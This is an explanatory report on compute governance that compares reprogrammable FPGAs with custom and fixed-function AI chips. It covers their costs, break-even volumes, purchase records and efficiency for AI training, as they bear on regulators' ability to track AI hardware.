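# Reprogrammable and fixed-function chips in compute governance: cost, diversion and monitoring

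## What reprogrammable, custom and fixed-function chips are

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is short for computing power, which the developers of the largest AI models get from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Governments already restrict exports of such chips, and researchers have proposed further measures, such as a registry of chips, their owners and their locations. These measures mainly target chips whose circuits are permanently fixed at the factory. The owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), by contrast, can change its circuit repeatedly by loading a new file. Whether this matters for oversight depends on what can change in each kind of chip, which the usual terms ("reprogrammable", "custom" and "fixed-function") don't make clear.

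### Training, inference and the reasons for tracking chips

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic, most of it multiplication of large tables of numbers (matrices), and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. Training sets the weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error *L* in the output, works out how that error would respond to a small change in each weight *w*, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

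$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the step many times. Inference uses the finished network, running the multiplications forward to turn a prompt into an answer. This leaves the weights unchanged, so inference only has to read them, while training also has to write to them.

According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, although many copies of a finished model may then run at once. They give four reasons why chips are a good target for policy. First, large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Second, chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can withhold them, whereas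 data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Third, officials can measure computing power and check reports of it. Fourth, a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon.

This reasoning works only if a chip's type indicates what the chip can do. An inspector who counts ten thousand accelerators (chips that speed up AI arithmetic) learns something about possible training runs only because chips of that type have a known computing power. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean only high-end data-centre chips targeted at AI uses, and they advise leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. That boundary is harder to draw for an FPGA, since the buyer decides what the circuit is for.

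### How masks print a circuit

An integrated circuit, or chip, consists of transistors, microscopic electrical switches, and the metal wires that join them. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, builds the transistors and wires in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each patterned layer, it uses a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The foundry washes away part of the coating, then etches or deposits material where the coating is gone. After dozens of these rounds, the wafer holds finished chips.

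From then on the transistors and wires stay where they are. A designer who wants a different circuit has to order a different set of masks and a new production run. Structured ASICs are a partial exception. The manufacturer keeps most layers the same from one design to the next and changes only one or a few, but still makes those changes in the factory.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of task, with a circuit fixed by the masks used to make it. A custom chip is an ASIC made for one customer to that customer's own design. Much of the confusion about these terms arises because neither definition covers software.

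### How a configuration file sets one

The foundry also uses masks to print FPGAs. An FPGA is a large grid of small logic cells with no assigned function, connected by dense wiring. It does nothing useful until someone loads a configuration file, also called a bitstream.

The core of a typical logic cell is a tiny memory called a lookup table. A table with two inputs, each 0 or 1, stores four bits, one output for each possible input pair (00, 01, 10 and 11). Storing 0001 makes the cell an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Storing 0110 instead makes the same cell an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 only when the inputs differ. A table with *k* inputs stores 2^*k* bits and can implement any of 2^(2^*k*) functions. A six-input table, a common size, stores 64 bits and can implement about 1.8 × 10^19 functions. Other stored bits control switches in the wiring, which determine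 which cells feed into which.

The configuration file holds all of these bits. Engineers describe the circuit they want in a hardware description language. The chip vendor's software then works out the contents of the tables, assigns them to cells, routes the connections and writes the file. Many FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a separate memory each time they start.

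"Rewriting the circuit" is shorthand, because the transistors stay where they are and the stored bits select one of the enormous number of circuits the printed grid can represent. For the user, the effect is much the same as having a new chip. *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the loaded code "gateware" and finds FPGAs in missiles, fighter jets, cars, mobile networks and data centres. Firms tend to choose FPGAs where a general-purpose processor is too slow or inefficient and demand is too small to justify a custom chip. Manufacturers often produce a single FPGA model for five to twenty-five years, partly because owners can move old devices to new jobs. A record of what an FPGA was doing when it was sold may therefore go out of date several times over its life.

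### Two questions in one phrase

The Atlantic Council study places chips on a scale from flexible to efficient. Central processing units (CPUs), the main processors of ordinary computers, are at the flexible end. ASICs, which can perform only the operations they were designed for, are at the efficient end, and FPGAs are in between. The scale works as a rough picture of an engineering trade-off, but it combines two kinds of flexibility. An FPGA is flexible because users can reconfigure its circuit, whereas a CPU's circuit is as fixed as an ASIC's and its flexibility comes from its program, a list of instructions in memory that the circuit carries out.

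Whether a chip's circuit can change after manufacture is a separate question from whether its program can. "Custom" refers only to who ordered the design, not to either of these properties. The table lists both properties for five chips. Two of them are 2026 products: Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI designed for inference, and HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas with the weights of one language model built into its circuit.

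| Chip | Can the circuit change? | Can the program change? | What a new task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processing unit (GPU) | No | Yes | New software |
| Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a custom chip | No | Yes, for work that is mostly matrix arithmetic | New software |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño, a custom chip for inference | No | Yes | New software |
| Taalas's HC1, one model in silicon | No | Hardly: a few settings and small add-ons | A new chip |
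| FPGA | Yes | Depends on the circuit loaded | A new configuration file, or new software if that circuit is a processor |

**GPUs.** Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many points at once. Neural networks need much the same kind of computation. A modern GPU usually has between 2,500 and 5,000 arithmetic units, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. For every calculation, these units read numbers from memory on the chip and write the results back. Software determines which numbers and operations they use, so the same circuit can train a language model, answer customers' questions with a different model or run a weather simulation. A GPU is not a custom chip in the sense used here, because the vendor sells one design to many buyers.

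The TPU is a custom ASIC, so a one-line description of chip types would class it as inflexible. Its central part is a square grid of units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid. Data then streams through, and each unit passes its result directly to a neighbour, so the finished sums come out at the edge without intermediate results going to memory. A 128 by 128 grid performs 16,384 of these multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle.

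The masks fix the grid, but software determines which matrices go through it and in what order. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* explains that a compiler translates the matrix operations in a user's code into TPU machine code, while the rest of the program runs on an ordinary host computer. Switching from one model to another, or from training to inference, just means compiling different code. A TPU can run a wide range of neural networks, but it can't run a word processor, and Google Cloud advises against using one for programs that branch often or need high-precision arithmetic.

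A chip labelled for one use may also be capable of others, as Google's latest generation shows. On 22 April 2026, Google introduced one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference, the TPU 8i (SiliconANGLE, *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training*, 2026). The 8t has more raw computing throughput and faster links between chips. The 8i can move data to and from its memory faster, which helps it answer quickly. But Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both "can run various workloads" and that Google split them for efficiency. A registry entry that read "inference chip" would correctly describe what the 8i does best, but it would not mean that the chip couldn't be used for training.

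**Inference-only ASICs.** Jalapeño is a harder case because its makers and reviewers describe it more narrowly. OpenAI (2026) presented it in June as a chip designed from scratch, with the chip company Broadcom, to run large language models. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) says the first generation is aimed at inference rather than training. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, goes further in its commentary *OpenAI Jalapeño*, where it calls the chip "inference only" and expects OpenAI to keep training with Nvidia's products.

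Jalapeño is still a programmable chip, not a fixed-function one. Programmers write for it in Gluon, OpenAI's own language. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of the analyst firm SemiAnalysis report watching it run several language models from different developers, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's engineers also showed them the chip running the video game Doom and a liquid-flow simulation in 32-bit arithmetic. It would therefore be wrong to call the chip incapable of the arithmetic of training, which, like that of running models, is mostly matrix multiplication.

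"Inference-only" is best read as a description of what Jalapeño is intended for. It does not tell us whether the chip could train a large model at a useful speed.

Changing Jalapeño's circuit, unlike changing its program, requires manufacturing new chips. When OpenAI wanted a more efficient version after the first samples, it had to send a revised design back for manufacture. OpenAI says the original chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry. Shan and colleagues put it at about sixteen months, counting from the hiring of the team.

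An ordinary accelerator keeps a model's weights in memory and can overwrite them with another model's. Taalas's HC1 chip instead has built-in weights for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. It can run no other model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, which contrasts it with Microsoft's Maia 200, an accelerator for various AI models.

A little room for adjustment remains. Taalas's co-founder, Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, writes that users can set the length of text the model takes into account and can fine-tune it with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds a correction to it, so that the chip computes with

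$$W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. Adapters of rank 16 (*B* is then 4,096 by 16, and *A* 16 by 4,096) have 131,072 between them, less than one per cent as many. They can shift the model's style or its skill at a particular job, but the 16.8 million numbers underneath stay put. Since training consists of changing weights, HC1 cannot train a new model of its own, and here the reason does lie in the circuit.

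HC1 is therefore close to fixed-function, though less purely so than a Bitcoin-mining chip that computes only one hash function. The label also fits awkwardly because HC1's one function is a language model, which will write a poem or code depending on the prompt. The important point for oversight is that HC1 has the abilities of a known model, and replacing that model takes new silicon. Bajic claims that Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. The approach may spread. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine the technology with its own GPUs, and the purchase has since gone through, according to the Russian-language news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

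Whether an FPGA runs a program depends on its configuration. An engineer can load a file that lays out a small processor in the logic cells, and that processor then runs software like any other. An engineer can also load a circuit that performs one calculation in a fixed sequence, with no instructions to change, and the device then behaves like a fixed-function chip until someone loads another file. Knowing that a device is an FPGA therefore reveals less about what it is currently doing than knowing that it is a TPU or an HC1.

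The most common AI chips can already change tasks, since a buyer who declares one use for a GPU or a TPU and then trains a model on it needs only different software. For a regulator, FPGAs may differ because their circuits can change too, so hardware sold for a radio mast or a laboratory instrument could be turned into an AI accelerator. How practical this is depends on speed and cost.

### Hybrid devices

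Many current devices belong in more than one row of the table. FPGAs have long contained some "hardened" parts, such as multipliers and blocks of memory, whose circuits are fixed by the masks. This saves space, since a hardened multiplier takes up less room than one assembled from logic cells. Newer products also put whole AI processors next to the reprogrammable logic on a single die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. AMD's Versal AI Core series, for example, combines FPGA logic with ordinary processor cores and an array of small vector processors that AMD calls AI Engines.

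The AI Engines have a fixed circuit and run compiled software, as a GPU does. A configuration file sets the circuit in the logic beside them, which engineers often use to prepare data and feed it to the engines. Either part can be changed without changing the other. Such a device is therefore reprogrammable in two ways, and a rule that classified it only as an FPGA would miss the processors that AMD included for AI work.

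## What each kind of chip costs, and at what volume

A company that needs a circuit for one job can pay a foundry to make it as a custom chip or load it onto FPGAs. Most of the cost of a custom chip comes before the first one is made, and each further copy is cheap. An FPGA project costs little to start, but every device is expensive. FPGAs are therefore cheaper in small numbers, and custom chips in large numbers. The two kinds of purchase also leave different records, which matters for oversight.

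### The break-even quantity

The one-time design cost, *F*, covers design, masks and verification, the work of checking that a circuit does what it should. Engineers also call it non-recurring engineering cost. If each chip then costs *u*, the total for *n* chips is

$$C(n) = F + un$$

Writing this once for the custom chip (*c*) and once for the FPGA (*f*), and setting the totals equal, gives the quantity at which the two cost the same:

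$$n^* = \frac{F_c - F_f}{u_f - u_c}$$

The FPGA is cheaper below *n\** and the custom chip is cheaper above it. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the custom chip costs $50 million to design and $200 each to make, while the FPGA project costs $2 million in engineering and $5,000 per device. The difference in one-time costs is $48 million and the difference in unit costs is $4,800, so the break-even quantity is 10,000. Including one-time costs, a buyer of 1,000 would pay $50,200 for each custom chip or $7,000 for each FPGA. A buyer of 100,000 would pay $700 or $5,020.

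Comparing chips one for one makes the FPGA look cheaper than it is, because a custom chip usually does more work than an FPGA running the same circuit. If one custom chip replaces *k* FPGAs, the denominator becomes *k u_f* − *u_c*. With *k* = 5 and the other numbers unchanged, the custom chip breaks even at about 1,900 units, which would replace about 9,700 FPGAs.

The break-even quantity also depends heavily on the design cost. If the design costs $500 million instead of $50 million, the break-even quantity rises to about 104,000 chips, or about 20,000 if each chip does the work of five FPGAs. Published estimates disagree most about the design cost.

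### Estimates of mask and design costs

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process, with denser transistors and more expensive masks. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) collected prices for eight nodes and found that a mask set cost $65,000 at 250 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* puts the cost at about $40 million at 3 nm. The most advanced chips need more than 60 masks.

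Even mask prices are uncertain. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) used a figure of about $1.5 million for 28 nm. A year later, *Moonwalk*, which shares three authors with that paper, put it at $2.25 million.

Most of the much larger figures for a complete design come from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). It estimates that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. But Shilov points out in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that IBS assumes a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything from scratch. Start-ups license whatever standard blocks they can, and large firms reuse their own. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) also gives $725 million, citing a newspaper's supply-chain sources,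 but the exact match suggests that this is probably the IBS estimate repeated.

IBS has also cut its own estimates as each node matured. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* compares the firm's 2014 and 2018 charts, between which the estimated cost of a 16/14 nm chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million. A later set of IBS figures, which ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes as maximum costs, is lower still where it overlaps with the 2018 chart. The table lists these estimates beside the mask prices.

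| Node | Mask set, Khazraee and colleagues | Mask set, SemiAnalysis | Complete design, IBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | $0.7 million | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | – |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | Over $1 million | $85 million (2014), $51 million (2018), about $40 million (2022) |
| 16/14 nm | $5.7 million | – | $310 million (2014), $106 million (2018) |
| 7 nm | – | Over $10 million | $217 million (2022) |
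| 5 nm | – | – | $542 million (2018), $416 million (2022) |
| 3 nm | – | About $40 million | $590 million (2022) |
| 2 nm | – | – | $725 million |

There is less evidence of what companies actually spent, and it suggests lower figures. SemiAnalysis reports working with several start-ups that produced 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the IBS figure. An industry executive told Semiconductor Engineering that Innovium, a maker of networking chips, built its first product with $150 million. The publication still considers the IBS numbers the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs, and reports on OpenAI's first chip are consistent with that. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave an estimated design cost of $500 million. *OpenAI Readies First Custom Chip Design in 2025* put the cost of a large-scale programme for a single version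 of a chip in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and suggested that software and peripherals could double it.

So the worked example's design cost of $50 million would be plausible for a lean start-up working at 7 nm, but far too low for a large AI company at 3 nm.

The unit cost of the silicon is easier to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* calculates that Apple's 3 nm phone processor costs about $40, while IBS puts it at about $50. AI accelerators use much bigger dies. About sixty of the largest fit on a wafer, so at the $30,000 per 2 nm wafer that TrendForce reports, each would cost about $500 before allowing for faulty ones. Memory and packaging add a good deal more.

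Mistakes add to the one-time cost. According to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, sending a design for manufacture costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, and the first chips may not work. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel needed six revisions before it could ship Ice Lake, a server processor, and by mid-2022 had made twelve revisions of its successor, Sapphire Rapids, without finishing it. Each revision takes months and requires at least some new masks, whereas an engineer can fix an error in an FPGA circuit by loading a corrected file. This favours the FPGA while a design is still changing, even for a buyer whose eventual order would justify a custom chip.

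### When a specialised chip pays for itself

Two papers from the University of California San Diego turned this kind of calculation into a method for data centres. Magaki and colleagues started from the total cost of ownership, which includes servers, electricity, the building and interest as well as chips. Let *T* be the yearly cost of running a job on existing machines, *N* the one-time cost of developing a specialised chip and its server, and *s* the factor by which the new hardware lowers the cost of each operation. Over a year, the switch saves money if

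$$N + \frac{T}{s} < T, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \frac{T}{T-N}$$

When the yearly bill is twice the development cost, the new hardware must cost less than half as much to run. The paper calls this the two-for-two rule. When the bill is ten times the development cost, an improvement of about 11 per cent is enough. A very large user can therefore justify a custom chip that is only slightly better than what it could buy, which is one reason the biggest cloud companies all have chip programmes.

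Magaki and colleagues estimated how large *s* might be by modelling four jobs at 28 nm, which were mining Bitcoin, mining Litecoin, converting video and running neural networks. They laid out real circuits for the two kinds of mining and took the other designs from published chips. They then simulated airflow and heat in the server and searched for the combination of chip size, voltage and number of chips with the lowest total cost. In their model, specialised servers for neural networks were 199 times cheaper per operation than GPU servers.

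That number is dated because the GPU was Nvidia's Tesla K20X, a 2012 chip without the dedicated matrix circuits of today's accelerators. Current GPUs include much of the specialisation that produced the gap.

*Moonwalk* estimated the other side of the inequality, the development cost. Khazraee and colleagues priced labour, design software, licensed circuit blocks, packaging and masks at each node, then looked for the node with the lowest total cost for a given workload. They put the development cost of a neural-network chip at $3.3 million at 40 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm. The 40 nm version was the best choice for anyone whose GPU bill would otherwise be between $3 million and $326 million. Across the four applications, 16 nm, the newest node in the study, paid off only for bills averaging more than $6 billion. The paper is accordingly subtitled "accelerators will use old silicon".

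Khazraee and colleagues' estimate of $8.6 million at 16 nm is about a twelfth of the $106 million that IBS gave for the same generation a year later. Much of the difference arises because they considered chips that repeat one small block many times and need fairly little new software, whereas IBS had in mind a large and varied chip. The lower figure shows that a modest budget can be enough for a narrow circuit on an older process, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a general AI accelerator that competes with Nvidia's.

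### Bitcoin mining from GPUs to ASICs

Bitcoin mining went through the whole sequence in a few years. A miner runs numbers through a fixed function, called a hash, until one produces an output with enough leading zeros. The first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins. A miner's income is roughly proportional to its share of the world's hashing, so anyone who computes hashes more cheaply takes income from everyone else.

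Magaki and colleagues describe how mining moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs, and from December 2012 to ASICs. The first three mining ASICs used 130, 110 and 65 nm processes, which were cheap because they were already old. At prices Khazraee and colleagues later collected, developing a 130 nm mining chip cost about $790,000, including masks. Companies with more capital followed with 55 nm and 28 nm chips within about a year, and by 2016 miners were using the newest processes available. Designers produced more than 27 different mining ASICs in three years.

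Bitcoin miners used FPGAs while the market was too small or too uncertain for anyone to pay for ASIC masks. Once ASICs arrived, FPGAs cost too much per hash to compete. Bitcoin suited the move to ASICs unusually well because its hash function stays the same, so a chip that can only compute that function keeps its value as long as mining is profitable. AI companies, by contrast, change the models they run every few months, which is why most custom AI chips have remained programmable and Taalas, with a language model built into its silicon, is still an exception.

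The early mining firms also show that a small company can order a custom chip. ASICMiner raised money by selling shares on an online exchange that dealt in bitcoins. Avalon and Butterfly Labs took advance orders and used the money to pay for development. An official who watched only the established chip designers in 2012 would have missed all three, although each still had to send a design to a foundry.

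Magaki and colleagues used press releases, blogs, an online forum and interviews with designers to work out which firms had reached which node. This worked well for firms that wanted customers or investors. For 21 Inc, the paper reports only "evidence" that the firm reached Intel's 22 nm process around December 2013. By then the industry was also moving from selling machines to running them in private data centres, so outsiders had fewer sales to track.

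### Custom AI chips in 2026

Custom AI chips now ship in large volumes. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that analysts often use as a unit. Even a design cost of $500 million, spread over that quarter's output alone, would add about $625 to each chip.

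The research firm DIGITIMES expects custom chips to overtake GPUs in number next year. Its forecast for 2027, which appears in 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, a Taiwanese news report, has about 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in all:

| Maker or type | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|
| All ASICs | 15.3 million |
| Nvidia | 9.1 million |
| Google | 8.0 million |
| Amazon | 2.55 million |
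| Huawei | 2.1 million |

These are projections, but their starting point looks sound because two estimates of it are close. DIGITIMES puts Google's growth at 134 per cent, which implies about 3.4 million TPUs in 2026, and Broadcom's third-quarter rate is equivalent to 3.2 million a year.

At such volumes, the prediction about old silicon has not held for AI. DIGITIMES expects about three quarters of these accelerators to use 3 nm processes. This fits the *Moonwalk* model, which recommends the newest node to users who spend billions. OpenAI, for example, has agreed with Broadcom on accelerators that will draw 10 gigawatts, using both 3 nm and 2 nm designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

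The industry behind these chips is small. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95 per cent of the market for helping customers turn their plans into finished layouts, and that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chips for all five leading American developers. A government that wanted to know about large custom AI projects outside China would have few companies to ask.

Without such access, outsiders have to estimate how many chips are shipped. Epoch AI uses press reports and Broadcom's remarks to investors to estimate how much Google spends on TPUs, then divides that by an estimated price per chip. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a figure the company published. These public estimates could be far from the actual shipment counts, which Broadcom and TSMC know.

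### One FPGA design for many buyers

FPGA makers need mask sets too, but they pay for each set once and recover the money from everyone who buys the part. If a mask set costs $10 million and the maker sells a million devices, the price of each device has to include only $10 for masks. Apart from any bulk discount, a laboratory that orders five devices pays no more per device towards the masks than a telecoms company that orders fifty thousand.

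All these customers receive the same device, and the maker doesn't need to know what any of them will load onto it. Because one part suits so many buyers, distributors can keep it in stock, and an owner who no longer needs it can sell it to somebody in a different industry. The part may stay in production for up to twenty-five years, which leaves plenty of time for units to be resold. When ASICs displaced FPGAs in Bitcoin mining, owners of the FPGAs could reprogram them for other work, but the mining ASICs that replaced them could only be used for mining.

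FPGAs may become cheaper. Their makers often use older manufacturing processes, and in *Reprogramming the future*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, Lee, Kidd and Schneier (2025) warn that new Chinese capacity could undercut American firms in important parts of the market. They expected that capacity within one to three years of mid-2025. Cheaper FPGAs would raise the break-even quantity, so more projects would stay with them instead of moving to custom silicon. Chinese companies would also hold more of the sales records, which US officials cannot readily compel them to hand over.

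### The records that each purchase leaves

Making a custom chip involves several organisations. Its designer often works with an outside firm such as Broadcom. The foundry produces the chip with a mask set specific to that design, and has the layout, the customer's name and the number of wafers ordered. A government can require foundries to report such orders, as some US rules already do. Because design costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, few customers will order just a handful of chips, so a custom AI project is likely to be large enough to notice. A state or company that values secrecy might still accept a loss on a small run.

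When a company buys FPGAs, the foundry's records show only that the FPGA maker ordered another batch of a standard part. The link to the user is a sales record, held by the maker or a distributor, that lists a model number, a quantity and a delivery address. It cannot include the circuit, because the buyer may not have designed it yet, and the address may be wrong after a resale.

This contrast depends more on whether a chip is made to one customer's order or sold from stock than on whether it is reprogrammable. GPUs and FPGAs are both sold from stock. A company that buys Nvidia GPUs, like one that buys FPGAs, doesn't pay for its own mask set and receives the same device as thousands of other customers, and the transaction leaves only a sales record.

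FPGAs differ from data-centre GPUs in who buys them. Nearly everyone who orders ten thousand data-centre GPUs wants them for AI or scientific computing, so the model number and quantity are good evidence of the intended use. An order for ten thousand FPGAs could come from a maker of radio masts, so further information, such as the exact model and the buyer's line of business, would be needed to tell whether the order was related to AI.

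### Cheaper routes to custom silicon

If custom chips became cheap in small numbers, large orders and dedicated mask sets would be less reliable signs of a chip project. Shilov (2026), in *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding*, describes a start-up, TYLsemi, that wants to bring custom silicon to small companies. It has yet to do so, but designers have long been able to share some of the cost.

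On a **shared wafer**, the foundry combines designs from several customers on one mask set. If ten customers split a $10 million set equally, each pays $1 million but gets only a tenth of the space on every wafer. Sharing therefore suits prototypes and small batches, while a customer who needs a hundred thousand chips will usually do better with its own masks. Design and verification cost as much as before. The foundry still handles a separate layout for each customer, but a mask set no longer corresponds to a single project. If a broker collects the designs, the foundry may know more about the broker than about the broker's customers.

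**Structured ASICs**, in which only a few layers differ from one design to the next, reduce the number of new masks instead. Khazraee and colleagues note that this lowers the one-time cost but brings "significant penalties". Fitting a circuit into a ready-made pattern wastes space and speed, which matters a great deal in AI training, where a less efficient chip costs its owner money every hour. For a regulator, a structured ASIC is close to an ordinary custom chip, because the customer still submits a design and the factory still makes it.

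**Chiplets** could make a bigger difference. These are small dies joined in one package to work as a single chip. A designer can put the fastest circuits on an expensive new process and leave the rest on an older one. Jacobs, in *Broadcom bets on 2nm stacked silicon to rival Nvidia in AI*, describes such a product for Fujitsu, with one layer at 2 nm and another at 5 nm. Broadcom expects to ship at least a million stacked chips by 2027. These are still large custom projects involving Broadcom, TSMC and a named customer, so they leave much the same records as a chip on a single die.

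The savings would be greater if companies could buy finished chiplets from a catalogue, an idea that Khazraee and colleagues trace to a 2007 proposal. The customer might then design one small die, or none, and pay a packaging firm to assemble the product using standard computing dies. No foundry would see the complete product. The computing dies would appear in a sales record, as FPGAs do now, and the packaging firm would have the best evidence of what the customer had built.

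## How much AI training FPGAs can do

The break-even calculation used an invented ratio of five FPGAs to one custom chip. The real ratio for AI training determines whether buying FPGAs instead of GPUs would be wasteful but possible, or impractical. Nobody seems to have measured it on a large model, but studies of other circuits, current hardware specifications and a few small training experiments narrow the range.

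### What reprogrammable wiring costs

On a fixed chip, a metal wire joins one gate to the next. On an FPGA, the same connection runs through a series of switches set by stored bits. The maker also has to provide far more wires and switches than any one circuit will use, because it can't know which connections its customers will want. The extra parts take up silicon and slow each signal down, so the clock has to run more slowly. They also raise the power the chip uses when its signals change:

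$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

Here *C* is the capacitance of the wiring (how much charge it takes to change a signal), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency and α is the share of signals that change in each cycle. A longer path with more switches has a larger *C*.

Kuon and Rose (2007) quantified all three penalties in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*. They took circuits from a public collection and from projects at the University of Toronto, and laid out each one twice, for an Altera Stratix II FPGA and as an ordinary ASIC, both at 90 nm. Because the two versions required different design software, Kuon and Rose dropped any circuit for which the two programs produced noticeably different numbers of registers. FPGA layout software gives a slightly different result from each random starting point, so they ran it five times per circuit and kept the fastest result. The table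 gives the average ratio of FPGA to ASIC.

| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Signal delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic cells only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Logic cells and hardened multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Logic cells and hardened memory | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| All three | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The factor of 35 looks extreme, so Kuon and Rose checked it against their model of another commercial FPGA design. In that model, the lookup tables and their registers filled only 3.4 per cent of the area, and nearly everything else made the connections configurable. If an ASIC needs only that 3.4 per cent, the FPGA should be about 29 times larger.

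Hardened blocks save a lot of area but hardly improve speed. Kuon and Rose estimated that a circuit using every part of the FPGA, including all the hardened blocks, would take up only 4.7 times the area of an ASIC. That is encouraging for neural networks, which need many multipliers. The delay figures somewhat understate the FPGA's disadvantage because they are for the fastest parts on sale. With the slowest parts, the FPGA's delay was 4.1 to 4.8 times the ASIC's.

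These chips are about twenty years old, and the test circuits were small. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, made the same kind of comparison for neural networks. They adapted three published designs for running image-recognition networks to three networks each, making nine circuits. They compiled these for a 20 nm Intel Arria 10 FPGA and used the same circuit descriptions for 28 nm ASICs. Laying out nine full-size ASICs would have taken too much computing time, so they laid out smaller versions and used those to correct their estimates.

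The ASICs calculated 2.8 to 6.3 times as fast as the FPGAs, and 4.3 times as fast on average. The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times as much silicon on average. Multiplying the two averages gives about 37 times as much neural-network arithmetic per unit area of silicon in an ASIC as in an FPGA. The design that lost the least speed on an FPGA passes data along a chain of neighbouring units. Boutros and colleagues think this suits an FPGA because it relies less on the slow wiring.

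Even the figure of 37 may be too favorable to the FPGA, because the ASICs were direct copies of circuits optimized for an FPGA. An engineer designing an ASIC from scratch would do better. Boutros and colleagues note that Google's TPU had almost 17 times as many multiply-and-add units as the first version of Microsoft's FPGA system, Catapult, and ran at 3.5 times the clock frequency.

They recommended that FPGA makers add more multipliers, support low-precision arithmetic better and rethink the on-chip memory. Hybrid devices such as AMD's Versal AI Core go further by placing whole AI processors beside the programmable logic. The FPGAs best suited to AI therefore owe much of that ability to circuits the user can't change. It is uncertain how far these additions narrow the gap with ASICs, because the recent papers discussed below compare FPGAs with GPUs.

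### Arithmetic and memory

An accelerator can be slow because it has too little arithmetic or because it is waiting for data. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula, the roofline model, to tell which:

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

*P* is now the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations the job performs per byte it reads. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip reads every weight to produce each token (a word or part of one). A 16-bit weight is two bytes and requires one multiplication and one addition, so *I* is about 1 and memory bandwidth limits the speed. Training processes many tokens together and reuses each weight for all of them, so *I* is much higher and the arithmetic rate limits the speed of most of the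 work.

FPGAs lag on both counts, though by less on memory. AMD's Alveo U280, an FPGA card with fast stacked memory, reads about 460 gigabytes per second. Patel and Singh list 2.9 terabytes per second for Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator and 7.37 for Google's Ironwood TPU, about 6 and 16 times as much. Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, takes up 13.4 gigabytes in 16-bit form. A memory system as fast as the U280's could read it at most 34 times a second, which limits output to 34 tokens per second. The same calculation gives about 216 for Trainium2.

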